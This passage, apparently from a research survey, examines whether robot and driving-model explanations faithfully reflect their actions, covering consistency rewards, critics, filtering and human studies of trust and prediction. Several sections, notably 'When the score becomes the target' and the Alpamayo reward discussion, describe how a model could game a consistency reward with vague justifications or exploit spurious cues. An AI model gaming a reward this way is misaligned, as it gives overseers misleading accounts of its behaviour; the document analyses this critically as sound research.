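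If the robot says that a run was atypical because its cost was unusually high, it is reporting the rule that classified the run, provided that the language model has copied the facts correctly. The test of whether the model copied them correctly was weak. The researchers counted the words in each text, leaving out common ones such as "the", and measured the similarity of the counts, which averaged between 0.71 and 0.87. This measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would count as identical. A better check would extract the facts from the shortened text and compare each one with the knowledge base.

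The explanations also cover only how the system classified the runs, not how the robot chose its actions, because the system compares runs after they have finished. It can report that one run had a cost of 3 because the robot was uncertain three times, but it can't explain why the detector was uncertain in a particular case, since that depends on a neural network that the ontology does not describe.

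### When one model produces both the description and the movement

These designs are hard to apply to a VLA because its output is a movement, which a short list of concepts cannot specify. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model to output both a movement and a sentence describing it. They used PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about three billion parameters, and recordings of a robot arm pushing objects around a table. Given a camera image and a long-term goal, the model produces a description of the next step and two tokens for the arm's movement in the plane.

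The same network generates both the sentence and the numbers that specify the movement. Whether the sentence can explain the movement depends first on their order, because the network generates its output one token at a time.

If the model generates the description before the movement, the words can influence the movement but need not, as with any reasoning written before acting. If the movement comes first, the words cannot have caused it, though they can still accurately report what the arm is about to do if the model bases them on the movement tokens. Such a report is useful to a person standing nearby, but it does not tell them why the arm is moving. Wulff and colleagues make the same distinction and aim mainly at this kind of transparency.

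They also report that producing the description often improves the movement. The table gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and recorded movements, where 0 means their directions are unrelated. The rows differ in how finely the tokens divide each dimension of movement.

| Steps per dimension | Movement only | Description and movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.145 |
| 25 | −0.011 | 0.097 |
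| 50 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 50, after extra training on questions about robots | 0.011 | 0.160 |

The joint output did better in three of the four rows, but even the best score is close to 0. The average squared error, between 0.0020 and 0.0024, corresponds to a typical error of 0.045 to 0.049, which is nearly as large as the largest movement the tokens could express (0.05 in either direction). When predictions are this poor, there is little for the model's descriptions to explain. The scores also come from recorded data, and Wulff and colleagues do not report any test in which the model controlled the arm.

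Even a larger gain would not show that the description explains the movement, because training on written reasoning also helped models that then acted without writing any. Changing the order made little difference, with a cosine similarity of 0.038 when the movement came first and 0.011 when the description came first.

Wulff and colleagues compared each description with a human caption and each movement with a recorded one, but did not compare the two outputs with each other. They acknowledge that the description is not guaranteed to match the movement. Even a match would show only that the two are consistent. If the description comes first, a tester could overwrite it and see whether the movement changes, as in the tests of stated reasoning. If the movement comes first, the tester could replace the tokens for a move to the left with those for a move to the right. If the description still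 reported a move to the left, it would not have depended on the movement.

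## Training and filtering for agreement between reasoning and action

A model that produces both a sentence and a movement may produce a sentence that contradicts the movement. Some researchers train models to make such contradictions less common, and others discard outputs in which the two don't match. Both approaches aim for consistency, which Foutter and colleagues proved is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

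### Learning only from explanations that fit

Wu and Mooney (2018) made an early attempt in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, using VQA-X, a collection of 29,459 questions about photographs, each with an answer and a human-written explanation. Such an explanation may mention something the model did not use. In one example, the model answers "surfing" mainly because of the surfer, but one of the human explanations depends mainly on the waves. A model that learned to imitate that explanation would cite the waves even though its answer depended mainly on the surfer.

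They therefore filtered the explanations during training:

1. An answering module, which stays fixed, divides the photograph into objects and answers the question.
2. Grad-CAM scores how much each object contributed to the answer.
3. Grad-CAM also scores how much each object contributes to the probability that a second module, which writes explanations, gives to the human explanation.
4. If the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is below 0.3, the program leaves that explanation out.

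About 30% of the human explanations failed this test. Wu and Mooney note that some may have failed only because the explaining module had not learned to connect the words with the right objects. They also removed explanations for questions the model answered wrongly, leaving about 15,000. In a further version, training also pushed the two sets of scores closer together.

| Training explanations | Agreement by Grad-CAM | Agreement by LIME |
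|---|---|---|
| 15,000 at random | 0.38 | 0.601 |
| Filtered | 0.45 | 0.651 |
| Filtered, with scores pushed together | 0.56 | 0.705 |

The improvement in the Grad-CAM column is unsurprising, because the filter selected explanations by that score. The LIME column is better evidence, because the training did not use LIME. The LIME score measures how closely the objects mentioned in the explanation resemble those that LIME ranks as most influential. But an explanation can mention the right object and still be wrong about why it mattered. For example, "Because the man is riding a wave" mentions the man, but the network may have responded to his wetsuit.

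Vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers can earn rewards by exploiting spurious cues. To address this, *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) first trains the model on examples of reasoning that another model has checked for logical consistency and agreement with the picture. Reasoning that passes this check may still not reflect the trained model's computation. Wu and Mooney's filter, by contrast, compared each explanation with an estimate of what the model had used.

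### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

The method in *Do What You Say* leaves the robot's network unchanged and checks its movements before the robot makes them. The network is a version of π0 that writes a plan, including the next step, and then generates the movements. On familiar tasks its plans were reliable, so most failures came from the movements. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would take the cream cheese.

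To close the gap between plan and outcome, the method tries to maximise the average of

R(what the robot observes after moving, the plan)

where *R* measures how well the outcome satisfies the plan. This measure does not depend on how the network computed the movement. The method works as follows:

1. The network proposes ten movement sequences for the current step of the plan.
2. Ten copies of the simulator carry them out.
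3. GPT-4o receives the step of the plan and pictures from before and after each sequence, and judges whether the step succeeded.
4. The robot adopts the first sequence that passes.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after training on the largest of three sets of demonstrations, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89 | 97 |
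| Reworded instructions | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 81 | 91 |
| Objects added or replaced | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera position | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 38 | 53 |

The check can only choose among the movements the network proposes. After training on the smallest set of demonstrations, the network succeeded on new combinations 18% of the time without the check and 16% with it.

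The method also had an advantage in simulation that it would not have on a physical robot. GPT-4o judged the actual results of each sequence, and once it accepted one, the software set every copy of the simulator to that sequence's final state. A physical robot would have to predict the results with a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings, and the prediction could be wrong. GPT-4o also made mistakes, particularly when it had to judge whether the gripper was touching an object or when other objects blocked the view.

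A high rate of agreement after this selection says little about the network. Suppose it ignores its plan and reaches for the soup half the time and the cream cheese the other half. If each proposal matches the plan with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *K* proposals matches is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.5 and K = 10, this is 99.9%, so the robot would almost always do what it wrote, even though the text had no effect on any of the proposals.

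The text does affect the robot as a whole, because GPT-4o compares each result with it. If someone changed "soup" to "cream cheese" in the plan, the check would reject the sequences that ended with the soup. "I made this movement because it fitted my plan" is therefore a faithful account of the selection, just as NICO's overlap rule faithfully explains why it discarded a label. It does not explain why the network proposed the movement. If all ten proposals would have picked up the soup without the plan, the plan made no difference to which object the robot took.

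*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) develops run-time monitors for driving that check whether the reasoning is consistent with the path, and tests them on 150 pairs from Alpamayo-1.5. It also assesses how reliable the reasoning is without using the path. This is useful because a car that follows a false description of the road needs a different correction from one that ignores a true description.

### Rewarding a car for doing what it wrote

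*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of the Alpamayo driving models from the chip maker NVIDIA. The model first learned to imitate recorded drives with a short written reason for each decision. People checked roughly a tenth of these reasons, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. The labeller used the two seconds before each decision to identify its causes, and the following six seconds to identify what the driver had done. The reasons are therefore an observer's account of why a human driver acted, and a model that learns to imitate them may give reasons that have little to do with its own computation.

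The developers recognised that a model trained this way could contradict itself, so they added reinforcement learning with a reward in three parts:

- **Reasoning.** Another model compares the text with the reference text and scores it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency.** A program translates the path into simple movements, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. It gives 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
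- **Path.** The reward is higher for a smooth path that avoids collisions and stays close to the recorded one.

The developers intended the second part to make the movement follow the reasoning faithfully. But the model can earn this reward either by changing its path to fit the text or by writing text that fits the path it would have taken anyway. Although the model writes the text first, it already has the camera images that largely determine the path, so it could learn to predict its own movement.

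The design also lets information reach the path without passing through the text. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the network that generates the path has access to the stored values for the images and the car's past motion, as well as the text. Another possible weakness is that reinforcement learning works on a version of the path written as tokens, while the separate network generates the path the car follows. Any consistency learned with tokens would have to carry over to that network.

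Tests by other groups have had mixed results. Manalu and colleagues describe the Alpamayo-R1 model they tested as trained only on examples, and Alpamayo-1.5 as having the same architecture but additional reinforcement learning. All three of their edits to the meaning of the text shifted Alpamayo-1.5's path more than Alpamayo-R1's. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a path depend more on what the text means, but the comparison covers all the additional training, so it does not show that a consistency reward was responsible. Agreement between the stated side and the side where the path ended did not improve, although this is a cruder measure than the reward, which can detect a brief nudge.

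*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable influence of the text on Alpamayo-1.5's path in any condition. When the model had camera images or its past motion, inserted texts that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration all led to nearly identical paths. The paper concludes that the model produces its reasoning in parallel with the path. That conclusion is too strong as a description of the architecture, because the path network reads the text. It is also hard to reconcile with the car that slowed for a yellow arrow after Karnik and colleagues corrected its reasoning. One study may count average shifts of about half a metre, like those Manalu and colleagues measured, as an effect, while another may count them as almost no change. This could explain part of the disagreement.

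### A critic that checks each step

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether reinforcement learning had improved Alpamayo's reasoning as well as its driving. They compared the model before and after this training on 200 driving scenes and found that its paths often improved when its reasoning did not. They measured sideways errors and errors along the road separately. The sideways error improved most reliably when the later model's reasoning text was better than the earlier model's. Along the road, when the two models wrote similar texts, the later model did about equally well whether or not its text fitted the scene. The earlier model did better only when the texts differed and neither fitted the scene.

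Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. Better driving with unchanged text does not by itself show that the text is unfaithful. If both versions of the model write "slow down for the truck", the later one may have learned to brake more accurately in response.

They then built a critic, Pinocchio, to reward consistency directly. It covers the five pairs from their proof, which run from the camera image through the scene description, justification and named manoeuvre to the path. They made 40,000 training examples, a quarter from each of four sources:

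- reasoning that the language model Gemini had written for recorded drives;
- the planner's own output before reinforcement learning;
- records in which one field came from a different drive;
- records in which Gemini had deliberately introduced a contradiction.

Gemini labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent, and a smaller vision-language model with four billion parameters learned to predict those labels.

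Four annotators labelled 100 examples to check Gemini's labels. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. Agreement was weakest on whether the justification fitted the scene. The researchers then tested the critic against Gemini's labels on 250 further examples, and its balanced accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across the pairs. They did not compare the critic's labels with human ones directly.

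One check also differs from the proof, which requires the justification to follow from the scene description. Gemini was instead told to ignore the description and compare the justification with the camera image. A planner could therefore pass even if its justification made no use of its own scene description, which would break the chain that defines a faithful model.

### The reward and its results

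The planner's reward is

r = −(path error) + Σ log P(consistent) + format reward

The sum adds the logarithms of the critic's probabilities for the five pairs, and the last term penalises output in the wrong layout. Using logarithms prevents four good steps from making up for a bad one. If the critic gives every pair a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one probability falls to 0.01 and the others stay the same, the sum falls to about −5.0.

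The planner produced 16 outputs for each driving scene, and training made those with above-average rewards more probable. Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They also trained four other planners from the same starting point with different rewards. The path error in the table is the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over six seconds. The other columns give the percentage of outputs that Gemini judged consistent.

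| Reward | Path error | All five pairs | Image and scene description | Manoeuvre and path | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Path error alone | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Judge compares with reference | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Text raises confidence in path | 5.55 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Own text preferred to swapped text | 4.20 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
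| Critic and path error | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

The critic produced the most consistent planner, and that planner's paths were on average only about 15 cm less accurate than those of the planner trained on path error alone. Most of the critic's advantage over the judge-based reward came from the two pairs that involve the path. The judge-based planner described scenes better, perhaps because its judge compared each output with a reference description. On about 15,000 American scenes, the critic's lead over the judge was smaller, 64.8% to 62.4%.

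Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final outputs, which weakens the comparison. A planner trained to satisfy that critic had an advantage when Gemini graded it, even in cases where Gemini's judgements were wrong. The rival judge was a different model that had not been trained on Gemini's labels. Four people had already labelled examples for the validation, so a similar check on the trained planners' outputs would have shown how much of the 3.9-point lead in Germany remains under human judgement.

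Two of the rival rewards address the text's influence more directly. Both rewarded text that raised the planner's confidence in its own path, one compared with having no text and the other compared with text for a different manoeuvre. Neither did well on consistency, which does not measure influence. The planner trained with swapped texts might depend on its reasoning more than the one trained with the critic, even though its text and path match less often. Overwriting the trained planners' text would show which one uses it most, but Foutter and colleagues do not report doing this.

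Reasoning can also influence an action without agreeing with it. When *VLADriveBench* inserted handwritten reasoning into the driving model ORION, the text meant to make the car accelerate was the only one that made it brake more than usual. A reward that measured only how much the text changed the path would have counted this as a success.

### The hazard test

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. To test this, they ran three of their planners on the 66 scenes with added hazards in which Alpamayo-1.5 had done poorly. Gemini compared each planner's outputs for the original and edited scenes. On a scale from 0 to 2, it scored the text, the path, and how well they agreed with each other and with the hazard. Only a 2 counted as a success.

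Since each scene had one edited version, the published percentages can be converted into counts:

| Planner | Text responded | Path responded | Text, path and hazard agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Path error alone | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

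Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes, not 66, possibly because Gemini could not score one. The paper's claim that its planner is 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo is therefore based on five successes for its planner and three for Alpamayo. If a coin toss had assigned each of these eight successes to a planner, the split would be at least this uneven about 73% of the time. The test gives almost no evidence that training for consistency improved the combined response.

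The difference in paths is larger, as the critic-trained planner responded in 21 scenes and Alpamayo in 10. But Alpamayo is a different model with different training, so the critic may not be the reason. The planner trained on path error alone is a fairer comparison, and it responded in 16 scenes. The texts of these two planners hardly differed. The critic-trained planner recognised the hazard and stated a suitable response in 12 scenes, and the planner trained on path error did so in 11.

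Even a clear improvement would show only better consistency, not that the text caused the path to change. The test also has no reported comparison with harmless edits, such as adding a parked car far from the road, to show how often the path changes when nothing relevant has changed.

### When the score becomes the target

Training a model on a score can teach it to improve the score in ways its designers did not intend, which makes the score a worse measure of what they wanted to assess. Wu and Mooney's results suggest that such training can still produce some real improvement. Their training directly increased agreement measured by Grad-CAM, and agreement measured by LIME also rose. However, the two methods estimate similar things, and neither shows with certainty what the network used.

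The consistency reward has a more obvious loophole. Gemini was instructed to treat a justification as consistent with the path if it was vague and made no specific claim about movement. "The car proceeds with care" would pass with almost any path, whereas "the car stops for the cyclist" could fail. A planner could therefore raise its score by giving vaguer justifications. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for changing the model too much from its original version, which would limit this effect, but Foutter and colleagues set the penalty to zero. They do not report whether the justifications became less specific.

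Vagueness cannot explain all of the improvement, because the planner has to choose its manoeuvre from a fixed list, and the match between manoeuvre and path also rose, from 73.6% with path error alone to 82.5% with the critic. But "lane keeping" fits most driving, so a planner that chose it more often would also contradict itself less often. Counting how often each planner named each manoeuvre, and how many of its justifications the path could contradict, would show whether the critic made the planner more accurate or only more cautious.

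## Experiments with people

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people's ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility. If two robots both say "I took the lemon because it is yellow" but only one robot's network used the colour, the two explanations should still get the same ratings on average. Asking more people doesn't help, because none of them sees the process that the sentence describes.

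How people use an explanation can be more informative. Experimenters can test whether it helps people predict a model's output or find a fault in the model, since both tasks have a right answer.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Simulatability is how well a person who has had an explanation can predict what the model will do on new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured it for six attribution methods. They collected data from 1,150 people online and had about 240 for each of three tasks after screening. Each person went through three rounds of the following:

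1. The person studied five pictures with the classifier's label for each. Most groups also saw a heat map.
2. The person predicted the classifier's label for seven new pictures, without heat maps.

Hiding the maps in the second step matters, because a map could otherwise give away the label without explaining anything. The score is

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

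so 1 means that the explanations made no difference. In the first task, the classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that look alike to a layperson. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the two animal tasks, half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so someone who simply named the animal correctly would have matched it only half the time.

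| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted about 82% of the labels for wolves and huskies, compared with 62% for people without maps. For the foxes, no method made a significant difference.

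Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which feature of that part mattered. Highlighting the snow behind a wolf is enough to suggest the classifier's rule, whereas highlighting a fox's ear leaves open whether its width or its pointed tip mattered. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This explanation is tentative because the study included only three tasks.

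The utility scores had a weak and possibly negative relation to deletion scores, the usual measure of faithfulness for heat maps. Deletion scores are themselves a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so this doesn't show that faithful explanations are less useful. But a robot builder can't assume that the method with the best deletion score will help users most.

Good simulatability does not prove that an explanation is faithful. If every lemon in a kitchen lies in a bowl, a person who thinks the robot recognises lemons by the bowl will predict its answers correctly, even if it uses colour. The new inputs must include cases where rival explanations predict different answers, such as a lemon on the bare table.

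### Finding a planted flaw

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, ran a similar test to see whether counterfactual explanations would expose a flaw in a classifier that predicts from a photograph whether a car can turn right. They deliberately trained the classifier so that cars on the left of the road, as well as cars on the right, could affect its answer. A counterfactual explanation here is an altered version of the photograph for which the classifier gives the opposite answer. To make one, their system represents the scene as 40 movable "blobs", many of which correspond to objects such as cars, and adjusts their positions and appearance until the answer changes.

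Zemni and colleagues sought volunteers familiar with deep learning and tested 40 people. All of them studied 16 photographs with the classifier's answers, and half of the participants also saw a counterfactual for each photograph. They then predicted the classifier's answers for 12 new photographs, half of which it got wrong. Participants who had seen counterfactuals predicted correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the control group (p = 0.0028).

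Finally, the participants described in their own words how the classifier behaved and whether they had noticed anything unexpected. In the group with counterfactuals, 13 of 20 (65%) found the flaw, while nobody in the control group did. An answer counted as a success if it contained the word "left". This is a crude test, since people can use the word for other things, but a split of 13 to 0 would hardly ever arise by chance. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025), a set of slides by one of the paper's co-authors, repeats these figures.

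The control group's answers also show how easily a plausible theory can miss a fault. One person wrote that the model refuses to turn right when there are yellow lines or when a car or obstacle is on the right. The part about cars on the right is true of the classifier, but the answer doesn't mention that a car on the left also matters.

Counterfactuals have a good claim to faithfulness because the classifier does change its answer for the altered picture. But the user still has to work out which alteration changed the answer. Rebuilding a photograph from blobs also changes some details before the system looks for a counterfactual. Seven of the 20 people who saw the results didn't mention the flaw. The group with counterfactuals also saw twice as many pictures as the control group. A third group that saw irrelevant alterations would have shown how much the extra pictures contributed.

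A larger study was less favourable. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people to identify which attributes of artificial images a model relied on. Counterfactuals did about as well as showing people various images with the model's predictions, and concept-based explanations did worse. The driving study had a different result from a similar comparison, as its control group also saw images and predictions. Counterfactuals may help most when the cause is an object that people wouldn't think to check, such as a car on the wrong side, but neither study tested this.

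Zablocki's slides describe a successor, GIFT, which leaves users less to infer because it puts the possible flaw into words. A language model looks for changes that recur across many counterfactuals and proposes general explanations, such as dense traffic in the left lane. An image editor then adds or removes that traffic, and the system measures how often the classifier's answer changes. This tests the explanation against the classifier's behaviour instead of relying on people's opinion of it. The slides report 100% flaw detection with GIFT, but give no sample size or procedure.

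### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured both trust and prediction with a physical robot. The robot had learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations. It combined a symbolic planner, which represented the possible orders of actions such as grasp, push and twist, with a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot opened bottles more reliably with both components than with either alone.

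In the experiment, 150 people in five groups watched videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw a live display of the planner's steps, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a written summary at the end. All participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Then they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table compares each group with the videos-only group.

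| Explanation | Higher trust | Better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and forces | yes (p = 0.019) | yes (p = 0.002) |
| Planner | yes (p = 0.027) | yes (p = 0.004) |
| Forces | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Written summary | no significant difference | yes (p = 0.036) |

The written summary seems to have helped people predict what the robot would do without making them trust it more. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, but this result is a reason to treat the two separately, since a person may correctly predict that a robot is about to fail.

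The researchers conclude that the components that earn the most trust are not necessarily those that contribute most to performance. The forces were particularly important for the bottle with the most difficult cap, yet showing people the forces did not significantly raise their trust. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. The group that saw the forces did not differ significantly from the group that saw the planner, in either trust or prediction. Five groups also allow ten comparisons, and if the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by ten to account for this, none of the differences in trust remains significant, although the two strongest differences in prediction do. Across all five bottles, the planner and the force network were about equally successful on their own.

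Every group saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so if the displays raised trust, they did so without showing that the robot was any better at its task. The displays came from the robot's own components, so the study does not show whether an invented plan, drawn just as neatly, would have had the same effect.

Ratings can also miss changes in trust over time. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, used a dual-task design, in which people do another job while supervising the robot. Explaining the robot's behaviour affected trust at first, but after several trials, people with and without an explanation trusted it equally. Participants' survey answers didn't reveal how their trust had changed. A single questionnaire after a short video could therefore miss both the change and how soon it wears off.

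### What people made of NICO's explanations

*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) is useful here because the robot explanations it tested were certainly unfaithful. Two virtual NICO robots played a board game against each other. One gave reasons for its moves, produced by 12 rules, such as that it had blocked its opponent from winning part of the board. The other only announced its moves. In a control group, neither robot gave reasons. The 92 participants watched three short clips online and bet on the winner after each one.

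People rated the explaining robots as more human-like and more lively, but not significantly more intelligent, competent or safe. Explaining did not make the robots more likeable or attract more bets. Across the two groups in which one robot explained itself, that robot received 90 of the 183 bets, or 49%.

Kerzel and colleagues later cited the study as showing that people perceive robots with verbal explanations favourably. This goes further than the original results, which showed gains on only two of the five qualities in the main questionnaire. Even those gains may have little to do with the explanations, since the explaining robot also talked more, as Ambsdorf and colleagues point out. It would be useful to compare it with a robot that talked just as much about something unrelated.

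In another study that Kerzel and colleagues re-analysed, people helped NICO learn to grasp by placing objects in its hand. A human experimenter instructed some of them, while NICO itself asked the others for help and commented on what it was doing, for example by announcing that it had failed to grasp the object. The second group stepped in unprompted more often and rated NICO as safer, livelier and more human-like. Kerzel and colleagues take this as evidence that a robot's explanations increase trust and engagement. But the groups differed in who spoke to them as well as in what they heard, so the effect may come from talking to the robot rather than from its explanations.

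NICO's comments in the grasping study came from the state machine that controlled the procedure, so they could accurately report which step the robot had reached, but they did not explain the network that moved the arm. The explanations in the two studies differed greatly in faithfulness, but in both, people rated the talking robot as livelier and more human-like.

### Comparing true and false explanations

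To test whether the truth of an explanation matters to people, an experiment must vary only its truth. Of the studies above, the one by Colin and colleagues comes closest. They gave one group heat maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, without using the classifier (last row of the heat map table). They conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The scores of 0.95 and 0.94 for the two animal tasks fit this conclusion, but the score for leaves was 1.02, and with about 30 people in each group, such small differences could easily be chance. The maps were also merely uninformative, and an explanation that consistently gave the wrong cause might do more harm.

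NICO's lemon request would make a good test of this. The robot could fail in half the trials because it misheard the word, and in the other half because its detector confused the lemon with a peach. One group would hear the real cause, a second would hear the other cause in an equally fluent sentence of the same length, and a third would hear only that the robot had failed. The experimenter would record what people did next. Someone who believes that the robot misheard will repeat the request, and someone who believes that it confused two fruits will move the peach away. The number of attempts before the robot hands over the lemon would measure how much a false explanation hinders people. A later round could let people choose between asking the robot and fetching the fruit themselves, to show whether they rely on the robot in the situations where it works.

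### The case for plausibility

Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, argue that for people without technical knowledge, an explanation succeeds by being plausible. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they accept that no explanation is perfect, but they draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people make sense of events by looking for plausible stories more than accurate ones. In their account, the robot and the user work out a plausible explanation together, over several exchanges if necessary. The user has to understand it and agree that it gives a satisfying account of the most likely causes.

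Whether an explanation is satisfying depends on the situation. A library robot that recommends a book has time to explain how the customer's past loans and other readers' reviews affected its choice. A rescue robot should be brief but leave out nothing vital. Papagni and Koeszegi also recommend that a robot begin by telling new users what it is for and what it can and cannot do, because people who have never met a robot may trust it far too much or too little.

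This is good advice about how to talk to people, and it corrects a fault in much of the technical work, where an explanation can score well even if nobody understands it. It is also milder than it may sound, because Papagni and Koeszegi want trust to match the robot's actual reliability and assume that the robot passes on information it really has. Their library robot would describe the factors that went into its recommendation, and the explanation would be faithful if it described them correctly.

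Agreement between the robot and the user does not ensure that an explanation is faithful. One proposed condition for plausibility is that an explanation should fit what both already believe. People believe that lemons are yellow, so they will accept "because it is yellow" more readily than "because it was in a bowl", even when the robot recognised the lemon because of the bowl. The user can ask further questions but cannot check the answers independently. If the replies come from a language model that has learned what people find convincing, a longer conversation may only make a wrong explanation more convincing.

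The explanations people expect from a robot also depend on its appearance. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people a picture of one of three household robots and asked what explanations they would expect for actions such as watering a plant. The robots ranged from a machine with a single arm to one that closely resembles a woman. Most of the 1,800 answers credited the robot with a mind, for example saying it wanted to look after the user's health, and such answers became more common as the robot looked more human. Others referred to sensors or programming. A designer who aimed only to meet expectations would therefore have to change the explanation when the robot's appearance changed, even if its software stayed the same.

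### When a false account does harm

Whether a false explanation matters depends largely on what the listener will do with it. If a library robot gives a false reason for recommending a novel, the customer can still read the first page and decide, so the explanation does little harm unless it hides a reason the customer would object to. A robot can also reasonably adapt its greetings, its remarks about its purpose and the length of its answers to the listener's needs. Papagni and Koeszegi's approach fits these uses best.

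A false account does more harm when people use it to decide how to treat the robot. If NICO mishears a request but attributes the failure to its vision, its owner may rearrange the fruit, get the same failure and stop asking for objects that the robot can recognise. An engineer who believes the explanation may retrain the detector without checking the microphone. A passenger in a car with the flawed classifier would expect it to turn right whenever the right side was clear, and could not anticipate its response to a car on the left. In such cases, and in accident investigations, an explanation has to be faithful enough to support the decision that depends on it.

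Papagni and Koeszegi themselves describe lay users as the most vulnerable group, because they lack the knowledge and the means to alter the technology. It is therefore risky to judge an explanation by whether these users agree with it, since they are also the least able to notice that it is false. A person in a kitchen usually can't check the robot's explanation the way an engineer can, by running the network again with the bowl hidden.

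The robot could let the user run a similar test. Suppose it says it mistook a bar of soap for a lemon because of the bowl, and the user doubts this. The robot could ask the user to put the soap on the bare table, then report how its detector classifies it there. It should not switch to a reason the user would accept more readily.
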